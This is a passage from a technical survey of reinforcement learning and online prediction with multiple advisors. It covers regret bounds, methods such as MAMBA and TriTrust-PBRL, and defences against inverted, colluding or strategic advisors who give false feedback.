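These results bound the agent's error in predicting returns but not the reward it earns. The comparator is the advisor or mixture that best predicted the returns the agent collected. If a pessimistic advisor best predicts the low returns an agent earns as a beginner, an agent with low regret will favour that advisor.

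The combination bound also doesn't cover the algorithm of Gimelfarb and colleagues. With their Dirichlet approximation, the predictions no longer multiply into a single average, so the proof fails. The approximation may still predict almost as well, but showing this would require a separate proof.

### A floor for the agent's losses

Adding a null advisor to the pool extends the regret bound to that advisor. If all five real advisors are wrong in every one of 10,000 rounds, Hedge loses 10,000 points using only those advisors, but at most 5,095 if the pool also includes a null advisor that loses half a point per round. The addition slightly raises the regret bound against every other advisor, from 90 to 95 points.

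The designer can strengthen this floor by giving the null advisor a larger starting share. If an advisor starts with share p, ln(1/p) replaces ln N in its bound. With η still at 0.036, if the null advisor starts at one half and the others at a tenth each, regret is at most 64 against the null advisor and 109 against any other advisor.

The agent's own policy can also be in the pool. The bound then compares the agent with how that policy performed during the run. This doesn't guarantee that the agent does nearly as well with advice as it would have by learning alone, because a policy that is still learning might have done much better if it had been in control and had more practice.

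Suppose the agent's own policy loses 0.6 per round at first but would lose only 0.1 after 1,000 rounds of practice, while one advisor always loses 0.4. If the agent weights the two with EXP4, with four actions and 10,000 rounds, the weight shifts to the advisor so quickly that the agent follows its own policy in only about 590 rounds on average. If the policy learns only from those rounds, it never improves. The agent loses about 4,100 in total, compared with 1,500 if it had ignored the advisor. This is still within EXP4's bound, because the bound compares the agent only with the policies as they were during the run, and the improved policy never existed.

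*Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (2016) presents an algorithm, Corral, for combining learners in this situation. In each round, Corral picks one learner to act and gives feedback only to that learner. It divides the loss by the learner's probability of being picked, so that the feedback is correct on average. Whenever that probability falls below a threshold, Corral raises its learning rate for that learner, so that the learner can regain weight faster if its results improve. In a run of 10,000 rounds, each increase is about 11%.

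Corral also picks a learner uniformly at random with probability 1/T. With five learners and 10,000 rounds, this gives each learner only 0.2 rounds on average, which is too few to learn much from. A learner picked with probability 0.02 also has its losses multiplied by 50, so it must be able to learn from rare, large losses.

An agent that trains its own policy with Q-learning can learn from an advisor's actions as well as its own. This reduces the problem, but the agent then learns mostly about the states the advisors visit.

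### When the best advisor changes

If one advisor is perfect for the first 5,000 rounds and always wrong for the next 5,000, while a second is the opposite, both lose 5,000 in total. An agent that also lost 5,000 would have no regret, even though it could have lost almost nothing by following the first advisor and then switching to the second.

Littlestone and Warmuth already had a version of weighted majority for this case. It stops reducing an advisor's weight once its share of the total weight is very small. With five advisors, β = ½ and a cut-off at 2%, in each segment of the record the agent makes at most about 3.1 times as many mistakes as that segment's best advisor, plus 21. The agent doesn't need to know when the segments begin.

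Herbster and Warmuth introduced *fixed share* in *Tracking the Best Expert* (1998). After each ordinary update, every advisor gives up a fraction α of its weight, which the others divide equally. In the example with one switch, with the best η and α for 10,000 rounds, the second advisor regains half of the weight about 73 rounds after it becomes reliable. Hedge would take another 5,000 rounds because the second advisor would have to make up all of its earlier loss.

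Fixed share is equivalent to running Hedge over every possible sequence of advisors. A sequence with k switches starts with the share

p = (1/N) × (α/(N − 1))ᵏ × (1 − α)^(T−1−k)

and its bound uses ln(1/p) in place of ln N. For five advisors, 10,000 rounds and three switches, the best α gives ln(1/p) = 33.1. With log loss, the agent is therefore within 33.1 of the best sequence with three switches. For losses between 0 and 1 in general, the bound is √(33.1 × 10,000/2), or 407. This is much larger than 90, but the comparator can be much better.

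Herbster and Warmuth also give a version for losses such as squared error. The extra loss is of order k ln N + k ln(L/k), where L is the loss of the best sequence, and the bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

### When advice changes later states

All these bounds assume that the losses in each round don't depend on the agent's earlier actions. This assumption can fail in tasks with states, where those actions affect later losses. Suppose one advisor knows a five-step route to the goal, and at each step the agent follows its advice with probability ½ and otherwise leaves the route. The agent completes the route only one time in 32, so the advisor looks almost useless, although the agent would succeed every time if it always followed the advice.

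One solution is to follow a single advisor for a whole episode and treat the episode as one round. If each episode starts afresh and returns are scaled between 0 and 1, the regret bound of 401 for five advisors applies to 10,000 episodes. Regret is then measured against the return of the best advisor acting alone. However, the agent can't combine the strengths of several advisors, and it never becomes better than the best one.

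Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor (2016), in *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings*, use the best possible policy as the comparator instead. The advisors take a majority vote on the action for each state. In stage i of learning, the agent gives this joint advice a weight of βᵢ and its own policy a weight of 1 − βᵢ. Its own policy comes from REGAL.C, an existing algorithm that is optimistic about what it doesn't know. The proof assumes that the agent can always get back to any state that matters in the long run, and that the designer knows a limit H on how much the starting state can affect the total reward. With S states and A actions, the regret is then, with probability 1 − δ, of order

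(1 − β + ρβ) × H × S × √(A T ln(AT/δ))

Here ρ is the advisors' regret divided by REGAL.C's, and β is the smallest of the βᵢ. With perfect advisors, ρ = 0 and the bound is REGAL.C's multiplied by 1 − β. In the experiments, βᵢ halved at each of ten stages, so β was about 0.001 and even perfect advisors improved the bound by only 0.1%.

The formula seems too optimistic for bad advisors. Suppose the advisors fully control the agent in the first of two equally long stages and have no influence in the second. Then β = 0, and the bound doesn't depend on the advisors, even though they controlled half of the agent's actions. The proof uses the agent's largest share of control, which is the cautious choice when ρ is below 1, but the proof should use the smallest share when ρ is above 1.

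Zhan and colleagues tested ten advisors at a time in three small tasks. With perfect advisors, the agent matched the best policy from the start. With advisors that gave random advice or always recommended the worst action, it did worse than without advice but still learned optimal behaviour eventually. This fits their general conclusion that bad advice slows learning but doesn't have to limit what the agent finally learns.

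### Improving on the best advisor in each state

Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, compare the agent with the highest value that any advisor offers in a state:

f(s) = max(V₁(s), …, V_N(s))

where Vᵢ(s) is the expected return if advisor i takes over in state s and finishes the episode. Their algorithm, MAMBA, repeats these steps:

1. Play with the agent's own policy up to a random step, then let a randomly chosen advisor finish the episode. Use the return to update the estimate of that advisor's value.
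2. Play a full episode with the agent's own policy.
3. Score each action by r + f(s′) − f(s), using the estimated values, and adjust the policy towards actions with high scores.

The score in step 3 is the agent's own reward plus a potential-based shaping reward with γ = 1 and f as the potential. Bayesian model combination uses the average of the advisors' scores as its potential, while MAMBA uses the highest score.

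MAMBA also avoids the bias against accurate advisors that comes from judging them by an unskilled agent's returns, because each advisor plays out the rest of the episode itself. But every advisor must therefore be able to act, which rules out heuristics that only score states and people who only label actions.

A small example shows why looking at each state helps. A trip has a river and then a mountain, and the agent gets 1 point for crossing each. Advisor A can cross only the river and advisor B only the mountain, but failing at the river doesn't end the trip. At the start, f is 1 because each advisor earns 1 point alone, and after the river it is still 1 because B can cross the mountain. The right move at the river scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and a wrong one scores 0. An agent that maximizes this score crosses both and earns 2 points.

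After n rounds, the expected return of the best policy the agent has had is at least

E[f(s₀)] + Δ − ε − O(b + √(v/n))

where s₀ is the starting state. The first term is 1 in the example. Δ is the gain from choosing the best-scoring action in each state, which is never negative and is also 1 here if the agent plays well. ε is the cost of using a type of policy that can't represent those choices. The last term comes from errors in learning: v measures noise, which matters less as n grows, but b measures bias from wrong value estimates and doesn't shrink with more rounds alone.

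This concerns only the best policy found during learning, so it doesn't limit the agent's total loss over that period. Errors in the value estimates also matter more in a large pool of advisors. If eight advisors all have a true value of 10 and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 11.4 on average.

The experiments used four simulated control tasks, with partly trained neural networks as advisors. MAMBA learned faster than both ordinary reinforcement learning and a method that imitates only the best advisor. Adding weaker advisors often helped, but less so in the more complex tasks. Cheng and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to the agent having to learn more value functions from the same amount of experience. The experiments didn't test advisors designed to give bad advice.

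MAMBA's λ setting controls how far ahead the agent looks. At λ = 0 it tries to improve on the advisors one step at a time, and at λ = 1 it does ordinary reinforcement learning. Larger values allow more improvement over the advisors but make learning noisier. In the CartPole test, 0.9 worked best and 0.5 worked worst.

### Later methods

In a state where every advisor is poor, MAMBA still uses the best of them as its standard. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) adds the agent's own policy to the pool, so the agent stops imitating advisors in states where it estimates that its own policy is already better. The paper's algorithm, RPI, also chooses which advisor to evaluate instead of picking one at random. The agent's own policy still runs for a full episode in every round, so it always gets practice.

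The bound has the same form and similar assumptions as MAMBA's, but f now includes the value of the agent's own policy at some earlier round m. The comparator therefore rises as the agent improves. Part of this gain is automatic, because the best policy in the run can't be worse than the policy from round m. Liu and colleagues report that their method outperformed the existing methods they tested on eight simulated control tasks. The value estimates can still be wrong, and the bound includes that error.

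*Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (2024) uses as its comparator a *max-following* policy, which in each state does what the advisor with the highest value there would do. The paper's algorithm, MaxIteration, builds such a policy one time step at a time. At each step, it runs the policy built so far to reach typical states, estimates every advisor's value from there, and follows the advisor with the highest estimate. It assumes access to a routine that makes these estimates accurately enough. The number of calls to this routine is proportional to the episode length times the number of advisors. For 200 steps and five advisors, that is on the order of 1,000 calls.

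The result is guaranteed to be close to an *approximate* max-following policy, which always follows an advisor whose value is nearly the highest. The choice between nearly tied advisors can therefore matter a lot. At the start of the trip with the river and the mountain, both advisors have a value of 1. A max-following agent that picks A crosses the river, switches to B and earns 2 points, but one that picks B fails at the river and earns only 1.

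## Advisors that are inverted, colluding or strategic

Regret bounds hold even when advisors lie. An advisor who is wrong on purpose usually knows the answer, so an agent can sometimes use that advice to do better than its best advisor.

### When reversing an advisor is safe

An inverted advisor is useful only to an agent that can reverse the advisor's labels. If the only advisor has C = 0.2, such an agent is right 80% of the time. An agent limited to non-negative weights can at best ignore the advisor and guess, so it is right half the time.

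Reversing an advisor's answers is safe when the question has two possible answers, the advisor's record is long enough and the advisor doesn't adapt. The record doesn't have to be very long. If only two of an advisor's first ten labels were correct, and all values of its accuracy C were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the advisor is better than a coin flip is about 3%.

The last condition is the hardest to check. As Bai and colleagues warned, an advisor who knows that the agent reverses its labels can mislead it by telling the truth. Reversal therefore gives an advisor with a bad record as much influence as one with a good record, whereas discarding bad advisors leaves them with none. The advisor can also do harm twice, first while the agent trusts its labels and again once the agent reverses them. With the Beta(90, 10) prior from the crowd-labelling experiments, the agent accepts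 80 false labels before its estimate of the advisor's reliability falls to one half. The advisor can then keep lying until the agent relies on the reversed labels, and tell the truth when an important decision comes.

### TriTrust-PBRL: trust that can be negative

TriTrust-PBRL (TTP), the method in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learns a signed trust value for each advisor. It works in preference-based reinforcement learning, where the agent has no reward of its own to learn from. Advisors compare pairs of trajectories, and the agent fits a reward model R to their answers. TTP assumes that advisor k prefers trajectory i to trajectory j with probability

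σ(αₖ[R(i) − R(j)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and αₖ is the advisor's trust. If R(i) is 2 higher than R(j), an advisor with α = 1 prefers i 88% of the time, one with α = 0 half the time, and one with α = −1 only 12% of the time. Unlike a fixed C, this lets the error rate depend on the question. When the gap is only 0.5, the advisor with α = 1 is right just 62% of the time.

TTP learns R and the trust values together by gradient descent. Write ΔR for the reward gap, and let y be 1 if the advisor prefers i and 0 otherwise. Each comparison then moves αₖ in proportion to

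[y − σ(αₖΔR)] × ΔR

Suppose α = 0 and the gap is 2. A preference for i pushes the advisor's trust up by 1 unit, and a preference for j pushes it down by 1. For an advisor who answers at random, these pushes cancel on average. If that advisor's trust has reached 0.5, the average push is (0.5 − 0.73) × 2 = −0.46, back towards zero. This argument treats R as fixed, but in practice R changes at the same time.

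The basic version trains badly, so the researchers made three changes. First, they limit each trust value to between −1 and 1, then divide all the values by the largest absolute value, so at least one advisor always has a trust of 1 or −1. Second, they weight each advisor's comparisons by the absolute value of its trust, which reduces a doubtful advisor's influence faster. An advisor with a trust of 0.3 then has 9% as much influence on the reward model as one with a trust of 1, instead of 30%. Third, they stop this extra weight from feeding back into the trust values.

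In a walking task with two reliable advisors, two random ones and one adversary, the full method earned a return of about 950. Without the extra weights, it levelled off at about 550 because the random advisors continued to influence the reward model. An alternative version that gave each advisor a single probability of answering correctly, much like C, reached about 850 and later dropped to about 700.

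Dividing by the largest trust has the same drawback as any set of relative weights. If every advisor answered at random, one of them would still have a trust of 1 or −1.

### Why comparisons can't settle the sign

The probabilities in TTP depend only on the products αₖΔR, which stay the same if the signs of R and every trust value are reversed. A model in which three advisors are honest and one lies therefore fits the data exactly as well as one with the opposite rewards, in which one advisor is honest and three lie. An agent that picks the wrong one learns to do the opposite of what it should.

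The researchers also prove that, under two conditions, nothing else important is ambiguous. Suppose that (R, α) and (R′, α′) give the same probability for every comparison. The proof leaves out advisors with zero trust and goes as follows:

1. σ always increases, so equal probabilities mean equal products: αₖΔR = α′ₖΔR′ for every pair that advisor k compared.
2. On those pairs, ΔR′ is therefore aₖ times ΔR, where aₖ = αₖ/α′ₖ.
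3. If two advisors compared the same pair and its rewards differ, they must have the same aₖ. If such overlaps link all the advisors, one number a applies to everyone.
4. If the comparisons also link all the trajectories, adding up the gaps along the links gives R′ = aR + b, and α′ₖ = αₖ/a.

Because the largest trust must be 1 or −1, a can only be 1 or −1. The constant b doesn't affect any comparison. More labels don't help determine the sign of a, since both signs fit any possible record equally well.

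The sign of the R that TTP learns depends on how training starts. R is initially zero everywhere and all advisors have equal trust, so the first training step amounts to an equal vote. If most of the informative advisors are reliable, R starts to take the correct sign, and the trust updates then strengthen the advisors who agree with it. If most of them lie, the same process produces an R with the opposite sign. TTP therefore needs a *reliable majority* among the informative advisors. Advisors who answer at random have little effect, so two reliable advisors out of five are enough if one of the others is an adversary and the other two answer at random.

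The test used synthetic comparisons with a known true reward and 200 runs per mixture. The table shows how often the final R pointed in the right direction.

| Advisors | R starts at zero | R starts large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

A larger test covered all 66 possible mixtures of ten advisors. When reliable advisors outnumbered adversaries, starting at zero gave the right sign in about 99% of runs, compared with about 57% for the large random start. With equal numbers of each, the result was close to chance.

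An overshoot is a more likely cause of the failures in the last column than the researchers' explanation, which is that a large random start points in an arbitrary direction and the trust updates reinforce it. Their explanation would make the right sign about equally likely in every row, but the results lean against the majority. Each raw trust value starts at 0.01, and the overconfident starting reward lowers all of them. With the published settings, the first step is about −0.05 on average, which makes every trust value negative, so the reward model initially inverts everyone's advice. At a third of the published starting scale, the step is only about −0.007 and the trust values stay positive. This fits the researchers' finding that the method still works at that scale, which is roughly that of an ordinary network.

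TTP also handled adversaries who lied only some of the time. When one of four advisors reversed its answers at random on half the questions, TTP's trust in it settled near zero. When the advisor did so on a quarter of the questions, trust was slightly positive. A single trust value per advisor can't do more than this because it doesn't distinguish the advisor's false answers from its true ones.

### Results on control tasks

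The researchers added TTP to PEBBLE, an existing method that treats all comparisons alike. They compared the combination with plain PEBBLE and with RIME and MCP, which are designed to limit the damage from individual bad comparisons. Three of the four simulated advisors were reliable and one was adversarial. Each advisor judged its own set of pairs, so the proof above, which requires overlapping comparisons, doesn't cover these experiments.

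In Sweep-Into, a robot arm pushes an object into a hole. TTP succeeded in about 85% of attempts, compared with 100% for a learner that had the true reward. RIME levelled off at about half of TTP's rate, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. In Cheetah-Run, a running task, TTP earned about 800, while no rival earned more than 570. TTP's success rate at opening a door also stayed high, while PEBBLE's fell sharply. TTP's lead in Sweep-Into and Cheetah-Run was smaller when the fourth advisor answered at random instead of lying.

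These differences are large over ten runs per method, but RIME and MCP were not designed for an advisor who always lies. The paper claims an advantage over its rivals on four tasks but tests them on only three. The fourth, Walker-Walk, tests only TTP, with different mixtures of advisors and numbers of comparisons. There, replacing a random advisor with an adversary usually helped when comparisons were scarce. With two reliable advisors, two random ones and 500 comparisons, the return was 533 when the fifth advisor was an adversary and 263 when it was random. When adversaries dominated the pool, extra comparisons didn't bring the improvement seen in other mixtures.

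### How returns expose a lying majority

The researchers suggest that future work could determine the sign using evidence that doesn't come from the advisors. An agent's own reward can provide this evidence. Suppose that R and its mirror image start with even odds, and that the agent's observed returns rank a pair of trajectories correctly 80% of the time. Each independent pair on which the returns agree with R multiplies the odds in its favour by 4, and each disagreement divides them by 4. Three more agreements than disagreements therefore give odds of 64 to 1, regardless of how many advisors lie.

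*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* anchors its estimate of each advisor's reliability, C, to the agent's own policy, so other advisors can't override that evidence. The experiment with a single inverted advisor tests this because the whole pool was inverted, and the agent still benefited from the labels. The experiment with eight advisors is not a test of it, since only three were less accurate than a coin flip.

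A theorem about recommendation systems gives a limit on what a colluding majority can do. These systems predict how a user will rate a product from other people's ratings, and *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) bounds how much false ratings can distort the predictions. If a fraction r of the data comes from manipulators, and the user has already rated n products, then for the class of systems it calls linear

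distortion ≤ (1/n) ln[1/(1 − r)]

With ten ratings from the user, the limit is 0.07 when half the data is false and 0.46 when 99% is false. With 100 ratings, both limits are a tenth as large. The theorem holds even if the manipulators coordinate, because the user's own ratings gradually show whether the honest or the false data describes that user better, and the false data loses weight. The formula has the same form as the bound for Bayesian model averaging, with 1 − r as the honest advisors' starting share.

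An agent without its own evidence has n = 0, so the theorem gives no limit. This agrees with TTP's result that a lying majority determines the sign.

The protection also disappears if the agent's own reward is wrong, because honest advisors then look inverted. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* therefore recommends that when an advisor's estimated C is low, the people running the system check whether the advisor or the reward function is at fault. If most of the advisors appear to be lying, a faulty reward is a serious possibility, since many independent advisors are unlikely to be inverted at once.

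### Earning trust and spending it

The liars considered so far lied from the start. A strategic advisor can instead give correct labels until the agent trusts it. Suppose an advisor gives 100 correct labels and then only false ones. The agent starts with a uniform prior over C and checks each label after receiving it. After the 100 correct labels, the agent's belief is Beta(101, 1), so the first false label multiplies the odds by 101.

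| False labels so far | Odds factor for the next label, plain count | Odds factor, forgetting factor 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 44 |
| 1 | 51 | 22 |
| 5 | 17 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| 31 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If an advisor has given 100 correct labels, it takes 100 false ones to lower its estimated reliability to one half with a plain count, but only about 31 with a forgetting factor of 0.98. Forgetting also limits how much trust an advisor can build up. After 1,000 correct labels, it takes 1,000 false ones to reach one half with a plain count, but only about 34 with forgetting, and a longer honest record would not raise that number.

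But an agent that forgets old evidence also lets a dishonest advisor regain trust faster. An advisor whose estimated reliability has fallen to one half can bring it back to 0.8 with about 46 correct labels, compared with 303 under a plain count, and then start lying again. Fixed share has a similar weakness, since it lets advisors regain weight quickly after a bad period.

The harm also depends on how much is at stake when the advisor starts giving false labels. Suppose the 100 correct labels concerned decisions worth 1 point each and the false ones concern decisions worth 50 each. If the agent follows the advisor until the estimate falls to one half, it loses 5,000 points with a plain count and 1,550 with forgetting. It loses 50 points on the first false label alone, which is half the total at stake in the 100 correct labels.

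An agent could reduce this by weighting each label by its stakes. The honest record would then be worth 100 points, and two false labels at 50 points each would bring the estimate down to one half. The weighting still wouldn't protect the agent from one false label on a decision worth 5,000, because the record changes only after the damage is done. To prevent that damage, the agent has to limit the advisor's influence before acting.

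### Capping damage by earned credit

Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes the *Influence Limiter*, an algorithm they published in 2007. It protects a recommendation system from raters who want to promote or bury certain items and may create many fake identities to do it. The algorithm processes the ratings for an item in order and records how much each one changes the prediction for a given user. If that user later rates the item, the system can calculate whether each change made the prediction better or worse.

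Every rater starts with a small amount of credit, gains more by improving predictions and loses some by making them worse. Before counting each new rating, the algorithm limits the rater's influence so that the most harm the rating could do is no greater than the rater's remaining credit.

Suppose the system measures harm by squared error, the current prediction is 0.5, and a new rater wants to move it to 0.9. If the true answer is 0, the move would raise the squared error from 0.25 to 0.81, a harm of 0.56. With a harm allowance of 0.01, the rater can move the prediction only to about 0.51. If the true answer is 1, that smaller move lowers the error by almost 0.01, so the rater's allowance nearly doubles. A rater who is right every time under these conditions can make the full move after seven ratings.

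Under this scheme, unlike a count of correct labels, a rater who repeats what the system already predicts changes nothing and gains no credit. In the example of the maze with ninety-nine harmless junctions, the strategic advisor would gain no influence from correct advice that the agent didn't need. Useful advice still earns credit that the advisor can use to do harm, but the advisor can't do much more harm than it has done good.

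The theorem also covers fake identities. A system is *(n, c)-robust* if an attacker with at most n identities can't cause more than c of immediate damage in total across all items. The Influence Limiter achieves this by giving each identity an allowance of c/n. Colluders can't increase their combined credit by having one identity spoil a prediction and another repair it, because the first loses what the second gains and can lose no more than its own credit.

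The theorem holds for any number of honest raters, provided that the number of fake raters is limited, the attack meets some mild technical conditions, and the user's later ratings show the truth. A learning agent would have to use observed returns instead of those ratings, and returns are affected by noise and unskilled play. The designer would also have to measure damage in units that reflect the stakes, since a small prediction error can do far more harm than a large one.

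However, the system then ignores useful information from honest newcomers. The table continues the example with smaller allowances. The last column shows how many out of 1,000 identities would get that many yes-or-no answers right by guessing.

| Allowance c/n | Correct ratings needed for the full move | Lucky guessers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 7.8 |
| 0.001 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 14 | 0.06 |

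Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater is at most of order log(n/c), and that any (n, c)-robust system must lose that much in the worst case, up to a constant factor. The second proof uses an attacker who guesses at random, because a system needs many ratings to tell an informed rater from a lucky one. No useful system can therefore resist an attacker with unlimited identities, since it would have to ignore everyone.

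The guarantee also leaves out indirect damage. A false rating can distort later predictions, after more ratings have arrived, but the algorithm counts only the immediate change. Resnick and Sami consider this a serious gap for recommendation systems, because an attacker who knows the algorithm can work out those later effects. The gap would matter even more for a learning agent, because one piece of bad advice can have a lasting effect on which states the agent visits.

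*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol for a community whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The protocol limits the most damage that each malicious or incompetent member can do, and this limit doesn't depend on the size of the community. The guarantee holds for every group of honest members at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. The protocol could suit a pool of advisors in which honest people disagree about what the agent should do.

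### Advisors that want influence for its own sake

An advisor that means no harm may still misreport its beliefs to make the agent trust it more. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) compares such advisors to pollsters whose income depends on a public accuracy rating.

In one example, one advisor thinks an event has a 49% chance of happening and another is certain of it. The agent lowers each advisor's weight in proportion to the absolute error of its forecast. The first advisor's expected error is 0.4998 if it honestly reports 0.49 but only 0.49 if it reports 0, so it does better by exaggerating. The agent then receives forecasts of 0 and 1 and has to break a tie, although the honest forecasts would have averaged 0.745, well above 0.5.

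Squared error removes this temptation. The honest forecast has a lower expected loss than any other forecast, at 0.25 compared with 0.49 for a forecast of 0. A loss with this property is *strictly proper*. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that standard weighted majority keeps advisors honest if the agent uses squared error.

But for an agent that picks yes or no at random, the relevant loss is absolute error, because that is its chance of being wrong. Selfish advisors make the problem harder for this loss. The best rules in the paper limit a deterministic agent's loss to about 3.41 times the best advisor's and a random agent's to about 2.62 times, compared with factors of 2 and 1 when advisors are honest. The standard deterministic rule can lose at least four times as much as the best advisor. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, no rule that updates weights in this way can bring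 regret per round down to zero.

These advisors care about their raw weight. Freeman and colleagues (2020) instead assumed that advisors care about their share of the total weight, which is the chance that the agent follows them. According to *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024), Freeman and colleagues showed that under this assumption, typical online learning rules no longer keep advisors honest, even with a proper loss.

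Exponential weights can reward an advisor for exaggerating. Suppose an advisor holds a very small share, believes an event has an 80% chance, and faces squared error with η = 1. Its expected share after the next round is highest if it reports about 0.90. The incentive to exaggerate is much weaker at the low learning rates that suit long runs. With η = 0.036, as in the earlier example with five advisors, the best report is about 0.803.

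Freeman and colleagues make each advisor's share fall in direct proportion to its loss. An advisor then maximizes its expected share by minimizing its expected loss, and under a proper loss it does this by reporting its true beliefs. When the agent sees only the chosen advisor's report, their version of this rule can have regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds in the worst case, however the designer tunes it. For 10,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is about 464, while √T is 100.

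This remedy assumes that advisors look only one round ahead, which is unrealistic for an advisor building a reputation. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, give the first method that keeps far-sighted advisors honest and still has regret per round that falls to zero. Before each decision, the agent holds a lottery over the whole record:

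1. For each past round, pick one advisor at random.
2. Give that advisor a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × its loss in that round.
3. Follow the advisor with the fewest penalty points, using small random numbers to break ties.

An advisor's forecast affects only its own chance of a penalty point, which rises linearly with its loss. If the loss is strictly proper, the honest forecast is therefore best for every future round at once. The proof assumes that each advisor believes the rounds are independent.

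The lottery makes the choice of advisor noisier. Suppose two of five advisors have average losses of 0.1 and 0.2. After 10,000 rounds, the better one has about 50 fewer penalty points on average, but the lottery ranks it ahead of the other only about 86% of the time. Regret is of order √(TN) log T, so it grows much faster with the number of advisors than Hedge's, which depends on √(ln N). Komiyama and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that any truthful method for far-sighted advisors must have about this much regret. When the agent sees only the chosen advisor's report, they obtain regret of order T^(2/3)N^(1/3) log T.

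None of these methods deters a saboteur. Because they make honesty the best way to gain influence, an advisor that plans to misuse its influence will be honest until it does so. Limits on earned credit are still necessary to guard against such an advisor.

The methods also assume that the advisors forecast events they can't affect. An advisor to a learning agent influences which states the agent visits, so it could steer the agent towards states where its own forecasts are good. Roughgarden and Schrijvers point to a 2012 model by Boutilier that comes closer to this situation, because its experts have a stake in the decision maker's action.
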